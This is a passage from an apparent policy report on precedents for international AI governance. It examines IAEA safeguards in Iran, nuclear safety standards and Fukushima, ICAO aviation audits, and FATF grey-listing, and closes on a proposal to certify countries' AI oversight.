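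On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. Inspectors stopped work when the attacks began and had left the country by the end of the month.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the bombing started, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. At 60% enrichment, the full amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Reports that Iran had enough for ten weapons if it enriched the material further, such as The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, rely on this measure. A year later the agency could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, although it believed that more than 200 kg of the 60% material remained at one site.

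The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. They also prevented the first inspection of a fourth. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran had told the agency on 12 June about a new plant at Isfahan, and that inspectors were due there the next day. Inspectors have never seen the plant and don't know exactly where it is.

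Diplomacy briefly seemed likely to restore access in September 2025, when Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return to all declared facilities. But Britain, France and Germany had already started the process that restored the old UN sanctions on 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Under the 2015 deal, sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no member could veto their return. This made it possible to impose a penalty, but Iran responded by saying it would suspend the Cairo arrangement, which it formally ended in November after another Board resolution.

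The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after the latest indirect US-Iran talks. Inspectors returned in June, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The referral was based on a finding the Board had made 15 months earlier. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, says the Board had delayed a mandatory step to give Iran more chances to cooperate.

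Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). When the Council met to hear IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi in late October, the two governments opposed putting the subject on the agenda but lost the procedural vote. The agency urged Iran in a report of 13 November to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Six days later the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Bushehr was still the only place inspectors had visited in the previous quarter, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

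Iran's foreign ministry says that it denied access because of American and Israeli aggression and that it has committed no violation, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks cannot explain the original finding, which concerned conduct since 2019. On access since the war, the agency says that Iran cannot legally suspend its safeguards agreement and that inspectors are ready to return. Still, the second round of strikes makes Iran's worry about safety harder to dismiss.

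A penalty deters cheating only if a government expects to avoid it by complying. Iran could reasonably doubt that complying would protect it after it lost sanctions relief in 2018 while keeping to the nuclear deal, and after it was attacked during negotiations in 2026. The bombing may have delayed an Iranian weapon by destroying equipment, but it also ended the inspections that would have shown how much nuclear material survived.

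### Whether the treaty reduced proliferation

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and North Korea is the only one that had joined the NPT before building them. Kennedy's fear is a poor estimate of what would have happened without the treaty, although supporters often cite the comparison as proof of success. Most governments may never have wanted such an expensive and dangerous weapon, and those that didn't were the easiest to persuade to join.

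Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this selection effect in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*. They used each government's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to join them, then compared NPT members with non-members that were similarly inclined. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann and Lupu concluded that the treaty had helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. If they are right, the NPT is an important exception to the weak average effect that Hoffman and colleagues found for security treaties.

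However, a state's general willingness to sign treaties may reveal little about its secret decisions on nuclear weapons. The dispute over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter raised the same problem about ministers' private views. The data are also limited, because few states have ever pursued the bomb. By the late 1990s almost every country belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left only India, Israel, Pakistan and a few others for comparison.

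Sceptics give other reasons for the small number of nuclear states. Jacques Hymans (2006), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that very few leaders have had the combination of fear and national pride that makes them want the bomb. On this view, there were few leaders for the treaty to restrain. Francis Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, gives more credit to the United States, which protected its allies, threatened to abandon them and sometimes considered force to keep other countries from going nuclear. Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that the threat of US sanctions has worked mainly on states that depend on the United States, by discouraging them from starting a programme. Studies of sanctions already in place miss this effect because they mostly cover governments that were willing to endure them.

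South Korea shows how hard it is to separate the effects of the NPT from those of American pressure. It ratified the treaty in 1975, while the United States was pressing it to give up buying a French plant for extracting plutonium, and it cancelled the purchase soon afterwards. A study that compares South Korea before and after ratification could credit the treaty with the results of American pressure. But each may also have depended on the other. The treaty gave the United States a rule to cite that most other governments had accepted, and inspections gave it some assurance that South Korea was complying.

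The treaty probably reduced proliferation, though the size of the effect is very uncertain, and none of these studies measures what the inspections themselves contributed. The best evidence that inspections helped is how would-be proliferators behaved. Iraq, Syria and Iran built secret facilities even though taking material from plants under safeguards would have been quicker. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq did plan to seize inspected reactor fuel between inspectors' visits, but only in a rush before a war it expected. Secret plants cost more and take longer to build, which gives other governments more time to find them.

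## The IAEA's safety standards and accident reporting

In its work to prevent nuclear accidents, the IAEA has almost no power over governments. It writes standards that they may ignore, and it reviews their plants and regulators only when they invite it. Many governments have put its guidance into law anyway. But Japan had taken part in the whole system for years before the 2011 Fukushima accident, and its regulator still had not made the operator prepare for a large tsunami.

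### How the agency writes its standards

The agency published its first safety standard, on handling radioactive isotopes, in 1958. By March 2024 it had 134 and was revising about a fifth of them (Delattre, 2024, *Overview of the IAEA Safety Standards*). They form three layers. The top layer is a single document, the Safety Fundamentals, whose ten principles include the need for an independent regulatory body. The Safety Requirements below it set conditions that governments and operators have to meet. One is that designers must take account of natural hazards such as floods. The Safety Guides recommend ways of meeting the requirements, for instance how to estimate the height of a tsunami. *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, notes that requirements use the word "shall" and guides use "should", which allows other, equally effective methods.

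The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) divides the work of producing a safety standard into 14 steps. Staff first explain why a new standard is needed, and committees of national officials and experts decide whether to go ahead. Staff then write a draft with specialists from regulators and industry. Every member state has 120 days to comment, and the committees check how staff dealt with each comment. The Commission on Safety Standards, also made up largely of national officials, endorses the result. Finally, the Board of Governors approves fundamentals and requirements, and the director general approves guides.

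The minimum times in the manual add up to between 31.5 and 43.5 months for a set of requirements, and between 28 and 40 months for a guide, which does not go to the Board. Some standards take much longer. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2020) set out the plan for a guide on national radioactive waste policies in November of that year, and the IAEA still listed the guide as being drafted in March 2026. *End of Term Report* (Gandhi, 2024) records that the committee for nuclear safety, which has members from 57 states, approved only eight drafts for final endorsement between 2021 and 2023.

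Some of this slowness is deliberate. The IAEA's (2025) long-term plan calls for stable standards, because countries write them into law, and for work on a guide to a new topic to wait until the subject is mature. It also calls for a review of how long each step takes. A similar process for AI would often produce guidance on models that developers had already replaced.

### Why countries adopt standards that do not bind them

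The IAEA's safety standards bind the agency in its own operations and bind states in any project where they accept its help. Otherwise, each country decides whether to use them. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Global Safety Framework*, many countries adopt, adapt or refer to the standards in their regulations, and others use them to check their own rules.

Copying the standards saves a lot of work. A country building its first reactor may have only a few dozen experts, and it can adopt rules that specialists from many countries have already debated. The officials who comment on drafts in Vienna often help write their own country's rules too, so they know the text and have had a chance to remove anything their government would reject.

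Countries also benefit directly from using the same transport rules. The IAEA's rules on packaging radioactive material are part of the binding international codes for carrying dangerous goods by sea and air. A country that insisted on different packaging could delay deliveries of isotopes to its own hospitals. This is a coordination problem, so countries follow the rules with little policing.

A sea wall, by contrast, costs the operator money whether or not anyone else builds one, so an operator has a reason to delay even when its country has adopted the right standard. Governments may also weaken a costly standard before they adopt it. Trevor Findlay, in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), writes that agreed standards can influence behaviour without being mandatory, but that agreement tends to fall to the lowest common denominator.

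### Reporting accidents after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted two conventions that September. The Convention on Early Notification requires a state to immediately tell the IAEA and the countries at risk about an accident that may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then the data that others need to predict where the material will go. The second convention sets out how a country can ask for help and on what terms others provide it, but does not oblige them to.

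A state has a duty to report an accident on its territory only if it judges that the accident could matter abroad. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel, but no government reported a release. Olivier Masson and colleagues (2019) traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses spent fuel at its Mayak complex. Russia denied being the source. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm health, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if Mayak was responsible.

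In both cases, foreign instruments detected the release without help from the country responsible. Hiding a large accident is therefore risky, and that risk may explain more of the reporting since 1986 than the convention does. An accident inside an AI company would leave no similar evidence in other countries.

The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990 to give the public a simple measure of how severe an accident is. The scale, which now also covers other radiation accidents, runs from 1 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States rates 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima rate 7.

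Countries rate their own events, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4, then raised it to 5 after a week and to 7 only after a month. The IAEA's own use of the scale also has gaps. A review team recently advised the agency to consider rating events at its own laboratories and reporting those at level 2 or above to member states, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*.

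### Peer review and invited missions

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, was meant to prevent accidents at nuclear power plants. It sets general duties, such as keeping the regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy, but has no penalties. It relies mainly on peer review, in which experts from other countries assess a country's rules and practice. Every three years, each party writes a report on its own safety, answers questions from the others and defends the report at a meeting in Vienna.

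According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), the parties submitted 5,481 written questions for the April 2026 meeting and received answers to all but 79. Of the 98 parties, 13 filed no report and 11 did not attend, but all 37 parties with nuclear power plants filed a report and attended.

The reviews are fairly mild. The groups that discuss the reports adopt their conclusions by consensus. In 2026 they identified 221 challenges and suggestions for improvement, and 229 good practices and areas of good performance. *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published by the Lithuanian regulator, VATESI, says that all the participants agreed that Lithuania was meeting its obligations. Only 12 parties had put their reports on the IAEA's website by the time of the meeting. The remaining reports were due to appear 90 days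 later, unless the government concerned objected.

Peer review also can't help a regulator when an army has taken control of a plant. One party said it could only partly fulfil its duties because of armed conflict. In its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), the UK government said Russia's presence at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant was preventing Ukrainian authorities from regulating it.

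Review missions go into more detail. A government can invite a team of foreign experts and IAEA staff to examine a power plant, or to compare its regulator with the IAEA's standards. A recent mission advised China to bring its rules into line with the latest standards (Nuclear Engineering International, *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*). A follow-up team usually visits a few years later to check on progress. In March 2026 one such team reported that Belgium had addressed the advice it received in 2023 (Dalton, 2026, *IAEA Praises Belgium's Commitment To Nuclear And Radiation Safety*).

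When the IAEA makes follow-up visits to power plants, it generally finds that operators have resolved, or made satisfactory progress on, more than 90% of the problems identified. But this figure measures only compliance. A plant that receives 20 recommendations, carries out the 19 cheap ones and postpones the expensive one scores 95%, even if the expensive one would have prevented an accident. The selection effect also applies, since governments choose whether and when to invite a mission. Findlay writes that the missions have improved states' performance, but gives no figures. A better test would track accident precursors, such as backup power failures, at plants before and after a mission and compare them with those at similar plants that had no mission.

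### Fukushima

Japan had been through four rounds of peer review under the convention before the accident in 2011. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. An IAEA mission examined NISA in 2007. The mission recommended that Japan clarify how NISA's role differed from that of a separate safety commission, and suggested a more systematic approach to accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand. It accepted that NISA was effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. Japan left NISA in the ministry, and no follow-up mission took place before the accident.

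The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared the Fukushima Daiichi plant for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that one could reach 15.7 metres. The company asked for more study, built no higher defences, and gave NISA the figure only on 7 March 2011. On 11 March a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the plant and knocked out most of its backup power. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

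A commission of the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. The IAEA's own report, published in 2015, found that Japanese rules had fallen short of international practice in reassessing hazards and preparing for severe accidents. The guidance was therefore better than Japan's practice. The 2007 mission could hardly have discovered the problem with the sea defences, because it reviewed the regulator, not the plant. It did examine NISA's independence, but its advice was mild and gave Japan little reason to change.

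In September 2012, Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a body outside the economy ministry, and required every plant to meet tougher rules before restarting. A new IAEA mission in 2016 urged Japan to improve its inspections, and it changed the law the following year. The mission probably influenced that reform, but the accident changed Japanese regulation far more than any review had.

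Reform of the international system was more modest. In 2008, a commission on the IAEA's future had recommended that states over time accept binding standards and binding peer review. In June 2011 Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, proposed reviewing one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random, over three years. This would have dealt with the selection effect, because governments would no longer have chosen which plants reviewers saw. But the plan that member states adopted that September only encouraged them to invite review missions.

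In 2013 Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new plants be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid contaminating land for years. The same aims would also have had to guide improvements at existing plants. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and the United States argued that ratification would take years and leave countries under different rules. In February 2015 a conference dropped the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains similar aims but is not legally binding. The declaration calls for improvements at existing plants where they are "reasonably practicable or achievable".

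The European Union had already put a similar objective for new and existing plants into law through a 2014 directive. Its members must also invite a review of their regulators at least once every ten years. The declaration's effect elsewhere is harder to judge. The 2026 summary report says that national reports confirmed continued alignment with the declaration, but governments wrote those reports about themselves.

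### The operators' own reviews

Findlay considers it a flaw that the IAEA kept the nuclear industry at arm's length for most of its history. The industry meanwhile set up its own reviews. US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 after Three Mile Island, and operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 after Chernobyl. Nearly every operator of a commercial nuclear power plant belongs to WANO. Its review teams, mostly engineers from other operators, watch staff at work and report confidentially to the plant's management.

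Confidentiality makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes, and reviewers who do the same job are hard to mislead. But the public can't see whether a plant has ignored the reviewers' advice. TEPCO was also a member of WANO, but before 2011 the association concentrated on how staff ran their plants and paid much less attention to whether the design could survive a disaster. It has since added emergency preparedness and some design questions to its reviews, and it now reviews each plant about every four years instead of every six.

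INPO has the better evidence of success. Emergency reactor shutdowns in the United States fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives INPO much of the credit for the industry's improvement, although the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules in the same period. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which Rees describes, INPO's years of complaints about poor management achieved little until the regulator acted. The NRC ordered the plant to shut in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top two executives soon left. The two bodies remain close, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) for the safety convention.

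### When voluntary guidance is enough

Nuclear operators are few enough to know one another, and they all suffer when one of them has an accident. Germany closed eight reactors within months of Fukushima, although their owners had no part in the accident. Operators therefore have good reason to share what they learn and to press a careless operator to improve.

Sharing the losses from an accident doesn't give a careless operator enough reason to spend money on preventing one. Suppose an accident would cost the industry 100, of which 40 falls on the operator responsible. An upgrade that costs 5 and lowers the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points saves the industry 10 on average but the operator only 4, so the operator would rather not pay for it. The other companies would gain 6, but they can only complain unless they are willing to expel the operator or an insurer raises the operator's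 premiums. A regulator can order the upgrade or shut the plant.

Japan had few operators, a shared reputation to protect, the IAEA's standards and WANO's reviews. The main difference from the United States was that Japan's regulator depended on a ministry that promoted the industry. Two countries are not much evidence, and Japan also faces larger tsunamis than most. Still, the comparison suggests that voluntary guidance works best as a supplement to strong national regulators. If a country had no regulator willing to stop an unsafe release, an AI body's standards and peer reviews would have much the same weakness there as Japan's system had before 2011.

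## Aviation safety and money laundering: audits of states with market consequences

When a country's regulator is weak, foreign governments or banks may refuse to deal with the companies it is supposed to supervise. Efforts to make civil aviation safer and to stop money laundering both rely on this pressure. In each field, an international body writes standards and audits states against them, while national authorities handle enforcement. The threat of losing flights or credit has pushed governments to pass laws and hire inspectors after years of neglect. It is harder to show that this pressure made flying safer, and harder still to show that it reduced crime.

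### Aviation standards that apply unless a state opts out

Fifty-two states signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago in December 1944. The convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 members. Some of ICAO's standards solve a coordination problem, since pilots and controllers need the same radio phrases and runway markings, and no country gains by inventing its own. Other standards, such as those on maintaining aircraft or training inspectors, cost money that a government or an airline might prefer to save.

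Expert panels draft most of ICAO's standards. A commission of aviation specialists reviews the drafts and asks every member state for comments. ICAO's Council, made up of 36 governments, can then adopt them by a two-thirds vote. A new standard takes effect unless a majority of all member states object within a period of at least three months, and no parliament has to ratify it. The process typically takes about two years, less than the minimum for the IAEA's safety requirements.

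A government can opt out of a standard, but Article 38 of the convention requires it to tell ICAO how its own practice differs. When ICAO amends a standard, governments have 60 days to do this. Under Article 33, members must accept one another's aircraft certificates and crew licences if the issuing country applies at least ICAO's minimum standards, but may refuse them if it doesn't.

Many governments report their differences badly. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* for 2022 to 2024 says that just over 60% of audited states have an effective system for finding and reporting differences. About 80% have trouble publishing significant differences in the official guide that foreign pilots consult. ICAO mainly blames a shortage of qualified staff and unclear procedures, which fits the managerial school's view that most violations are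 not deliberate.

### What the auditors measure

ICAO began compulsory safety audits in 1999, after accidents had increased in the late 1980s and 1990s. The auditors examine whether a state is able to supervise airlines, but don't inspect the airlines themselves. They use a standard list of questions about the state's laws, staff and inspections. The list in use from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions, and a state's score is the share of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily. A state that satisfied the auditors on 480 of 700 applicable questions would score about 69%. Each question counts equally, so a missing procedure can lower the score as much as a missing inspection programme. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

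The average for 159 states rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024, but some parts of their oversight systems improved much more than others.

| Part of the state's oversight system | Average score in 2014 (%) | Average score in 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Responsible authorities and their resources | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
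| Guidance and tools for inspectors | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolution of safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The first five parts, which create the ability to regulate, improved by an average of 9.6 points, while the last three, which involve using it, improved by only 3.7. A parliament can pass a law once, but surveillance needs competent inspectors every year. Airlines often pay inspectors better, and ICAO reports that 45% of states cannot recruit and keep enough of them.

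When ICAO compared states' latest audits with their previous ones, 50 states' scores had risen by an average of 21 points and 39 had fallen by an average of 15. ICAO takes the overall gain as a sign that audits work. But 44% of the scores fell, so either many states let their systems decay or the scores depend a good deal on which questions the auditors ask.

The audits are also infrequent. ICAO carried out 36 in the three years to 2024, along with narrower visits and document checks. At that pace, auditing every member once would take 16 years.

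### How other countries give the audits force

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, New York, killing 73 people. Two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to assess whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. If a government falls short, its airlines cannot start flying to the United States or add flights there, and US airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under US flight numbers. Since 2006 the European Union has published a list of banned airlines, which can include every airline from a country with poor supervision. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum.

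Governments impose these restrictions to protect their own passengers, and they lose little by doing so because another airline can usually fly the route. They don't have to persuade the UN Security Council or make a sacrifice on behalf of other states. In the earlier model, inspections by ICAO or the FAA provide much of p, the chance of detection, and the importing countries impose s, the penalty.

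Thailand shows how quickly an audit can lead to market penalties. ICAO audited the country in January 2015 and found serious weaknesses in how it certified airlines. By the end of March, Japan and South Korea were refusing to approve new flights by Thai carriers. ICAO published a formal safety warning in June, and Thailand replaced its regulator that October and began to recheck its international airlines. The FAA downgraded Thailand in December. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore the country's rating until April 2025. Thai Airways had given up its last US route before the downgrade, so the restrictions in Asia probably hurt more. Thailand probably would not have rebuilt its regulator so fast without those restrictions.

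Countries can also deny market access to a powerful country's products. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the EU did so a day later, before the FAA acted. An audit of the US government's general procedures was unlikely to reveal the fault in the aircraft's software, and foreign regulators had relied on the FAA's judgement until the crashes.

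### Audit scores and accidents

Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* quotes an ICAO document, based on audits of 93% of ICAO's members, in which better audit scores correlated with lower accident rates. But rich countries tend to have better regulators as well as newer aircraft, better radar and longer runways, so they would probably have fewer accidents even without audits.

ICAO has also compared the number of fatal accidents with a projection, which applied the lowest accident rate of any year between 1975 and 1999 to the traffic of later years. It found far fewer accidents than projected. But flying was already becoming safer before 1999, so the difference includes any improvement that would have happened without the audits. ICAO says new technology and other oversight measures also contributed.

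The audits probably prevented some accidents, since they exposed regulators that could not do their job and some of those regulators then improved. Nobody knows how many accidents they prevented. Bans may protect foreign passengers while doing little for people who fly on domestic routes in the banned country.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in 1989 to combat money laundering, which means disguising the criminal origin of money. FATF has no founding treaty. Despite its name, it has become a permanent body, with a small secretariat and regular member meetings. It issued 40 Recommendations in 1990 and has revised them several times, adding terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001. Under the Recommendations, countries should, among other things, make banks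 identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and be able to find out who really owns a company.

In 2022, FATF had 39 members, and nine regional bodies extended its work to more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF, 2022, *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*). These jurisdictions check one another through mutual evaluation, a peer review that includes a visit to the country. The evaluators give two sets of ratings. The technical compliance ratings measure whether the country has the laws and powers set out in each of the 40 Recommendations. The effectiveness ratings measure whether its system achieves 11 outcomes, such as convicting money launderers and depriving criminals of their profits.

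A country with a bad evaluation usually gets a year to improve. If it does not, FATF may put it on the grey list, which is for countries that have agreed to a plan for fixing their weaknesses. The black list is for the most serious cases, and in 2025 it consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF asks its members to apply stricter checks to dealings with blacklisted countries and, in the worst cases, to limit financial ties. It does not ask for automatic restrictions on grey-listed countries, but banks may choose to avoid those countries. The EU has its own list of high-risk countries, largely based on FATF's, and European banks must by law examine transactions involving the countries on it more closely.

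### Pakistan's route off the grey list

FATF put Pakistan on the grey list in June 2018, with a plan of 27 actions that mostly concerned terrorist financing. By October 2019 Pakistan had largely completed only five of the 27, and FATF warned that the country could be put on the black list. An evaluation published that month found Pakistan compliant or largely compliant with only 10 of the 40 Recommendations and rated its effectiveness as low on 10 of the 11 outcomes.

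Pakistan then passed several laws and began to prosecute people it had long left alone. In February 2020 a court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of terrorist financing. India and the United States blame the group for the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, which killed 166 people. In 2022 Pakistan also convicted Sajid Mir, whom the United States accuses of planning those attacks. Pakistani officials had earlier claimed he was dead. FATF had meanwhile added seven actions on money laundering. It judged all 34 actions complete in June 2022, sent a team to check, and removed Pakistan from the list that October.

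The prosecutions are better evidence than the new laws, because jailing militants whom parts of the state had tolerated was politically difficult. FATF was not the only cause. Pakistan borrowed from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 2019 on terms that included action against money laundering and terrorist financing, and the United States was also pressing it. Its removal from the grey list also does not prove that the change will last, because Pakistan had been on the list before, from 2012 to 2015, and had left it by completing an earlier plan.

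### Do banks punish listed countries?

Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) gives the best-known explanation of why listing works. Morse argues that banks and investors treat a credible international body's list as information about risk and may then restrict a listed country's access to capital, which gives its government a reason to comply. She found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than others did, and that the effect was stronger in countries that depended more on international markets.

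Studies of financial flows disagree about how strongly markets react to listing. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021), in the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) found in data on payments between banks that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. But Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, report results that cast doubt on the market explanation, and say earlier work did too.

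The effect of listing is difficult to isolate because countries often get listed when they are already in trouble. An investor might leave Pakistan because of the list, or because of its balance-of-payments crisis. The lists could still work even if their effect on markets is doubtful. Finance ministers may act because they expect banks to leave, even if most banks would have stayed. Officials also dislike having to explain their country's failures at every FATF meeting. Banks have had reason to be nervous since 2012, when HSBC agreed to pay US authorities $1.9 billion over its failure to stop money laundering and its breaches of sanctions.

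### Better laws, poor results

FATF reports that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its Recommendations into law by 2022, up from 36% in 2012. The results in practice were much worse. Of 120 countries evaluated, 97% had low or moderate effectiveness at getting banks, lawyers, estate agents and other businesses to prevent money laundering, and only about 10% supervised those businesses effectively. Just over half had adequate laws on who owns companies and trusts, but only 9% were substantially effective at keeping criminals from hiding behind them. FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach.

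The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because FATF updates a country's legal ratings when the country passes new laws, but the effectiveness ratings date from the original evaluation and miss later improvement. Even so, later improvement could not plausibly have raised the 9% to anywhere near 76%.

*Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Pol, 2020) estimates that the anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs businesses over a hundred times as much as authorities recover from criminals. These figures rest on rough guesses about the size of the criminal economy, and they leave out crimes that never happened because the money would have been too hard to hide. But nobody has produced good evidence that this deterrence is large, and FATF agrees that governments recover only a tiny fraction of the proceeds of crime.

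Anti-money-laundering rules also hurt people who have committed no crime. A bank that earns little from a poor country can avoid the risk of a fine by closing its accounts there. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the account of Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money to Somalia, where many families lived on such transfers and had access to hardly any banks. The number of banks worldwide that handle payments for foreign banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although low profits also contributed. Al-Jarani, in *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford To) Win*, notes that the rules on terrorist financing borrow heavily from laws written to fight drug cartels and organised crime. A poor country where most people use cash may have to build an expensive system that does little about its main problems.

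FATF responded in October 2024 by changing its criteria for listing countries. It now concentrates on its own members, on rich countries and on countries with large financial sectors, and it normally gives the least developed countries two years to improve instead of one.

Powerful countries still have less to fear from a bad audit. FATF's 2016 evaluation of the United States found it non-compliant on identifying the owners of companies, but FATF never put the country on its grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the rating in 2024. A year later, the US Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement.

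### Certifying countries' oversight of AI

Trager and colleagues, a group of 12 that included two Microsoft employees, proposed using the same method for civilian AI. Their International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that meet them, not individual companies or models. National regulators would handle daily regulation, as they do in aviation, and would report enough about it for the organisation to judge their competence.

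Under this proposal, a certified country would require licences for large AI models, the companies that train them and big data centres. The suggested thresholds, given as examples, are more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model and more than 1,000 specialised chips in a data centre. A developer would describe its project to the regulator before training began, and the developer or an outside tester would evaluate the risks. Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers. Countries without the expertise to run such a system could ask the international organisation to monitor their companies, which might avoid some of the harm that FATF's rules have done to poor countries.

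Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries. The ozone treaty restricts trade with outsiders in a similar way, and French President Emmanuel Macron has called for tying market access to AI safety principles. Trager and colleagues add the option of making these restrictions a condition of certification. Each government would normally prefer to leave the cost of punishing a violator to others, but under this rule a government that kept trading with the violator would risk losing its own certification.

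An advantage of the proposal over an international AI inspectorate is that national inspectors would see a company's secrets but foreign officials generally would not. Some risk to those secrets remains because writing good standards requires knowing how the newest systems work. For instance, a limit based on computing power becomes too loose when developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. A government might ask the organisation to lower the limit without explaining why, but other members would then have to take the advice on trust.

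The precedents are weaker evidence than the proposal suggests. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite enormous growth in traffic. But ICAO audited no one for most of those 75 years, and jet engines and modern radar arrived during the same period. Trager and colleagues also cite a rise in compliance with FATF's Recommendations to 76%, but that figure measures whether countries have the required laws. If certification of AI oversight followed the same course, many countries would soon have a licensing statute, but few would have stopped an unsafe release. The proposal does call for judging a regulator's capacity and results, as FATF tries to, but FATF's experience suggests that members would meet those standards much less often than the legal requirements.

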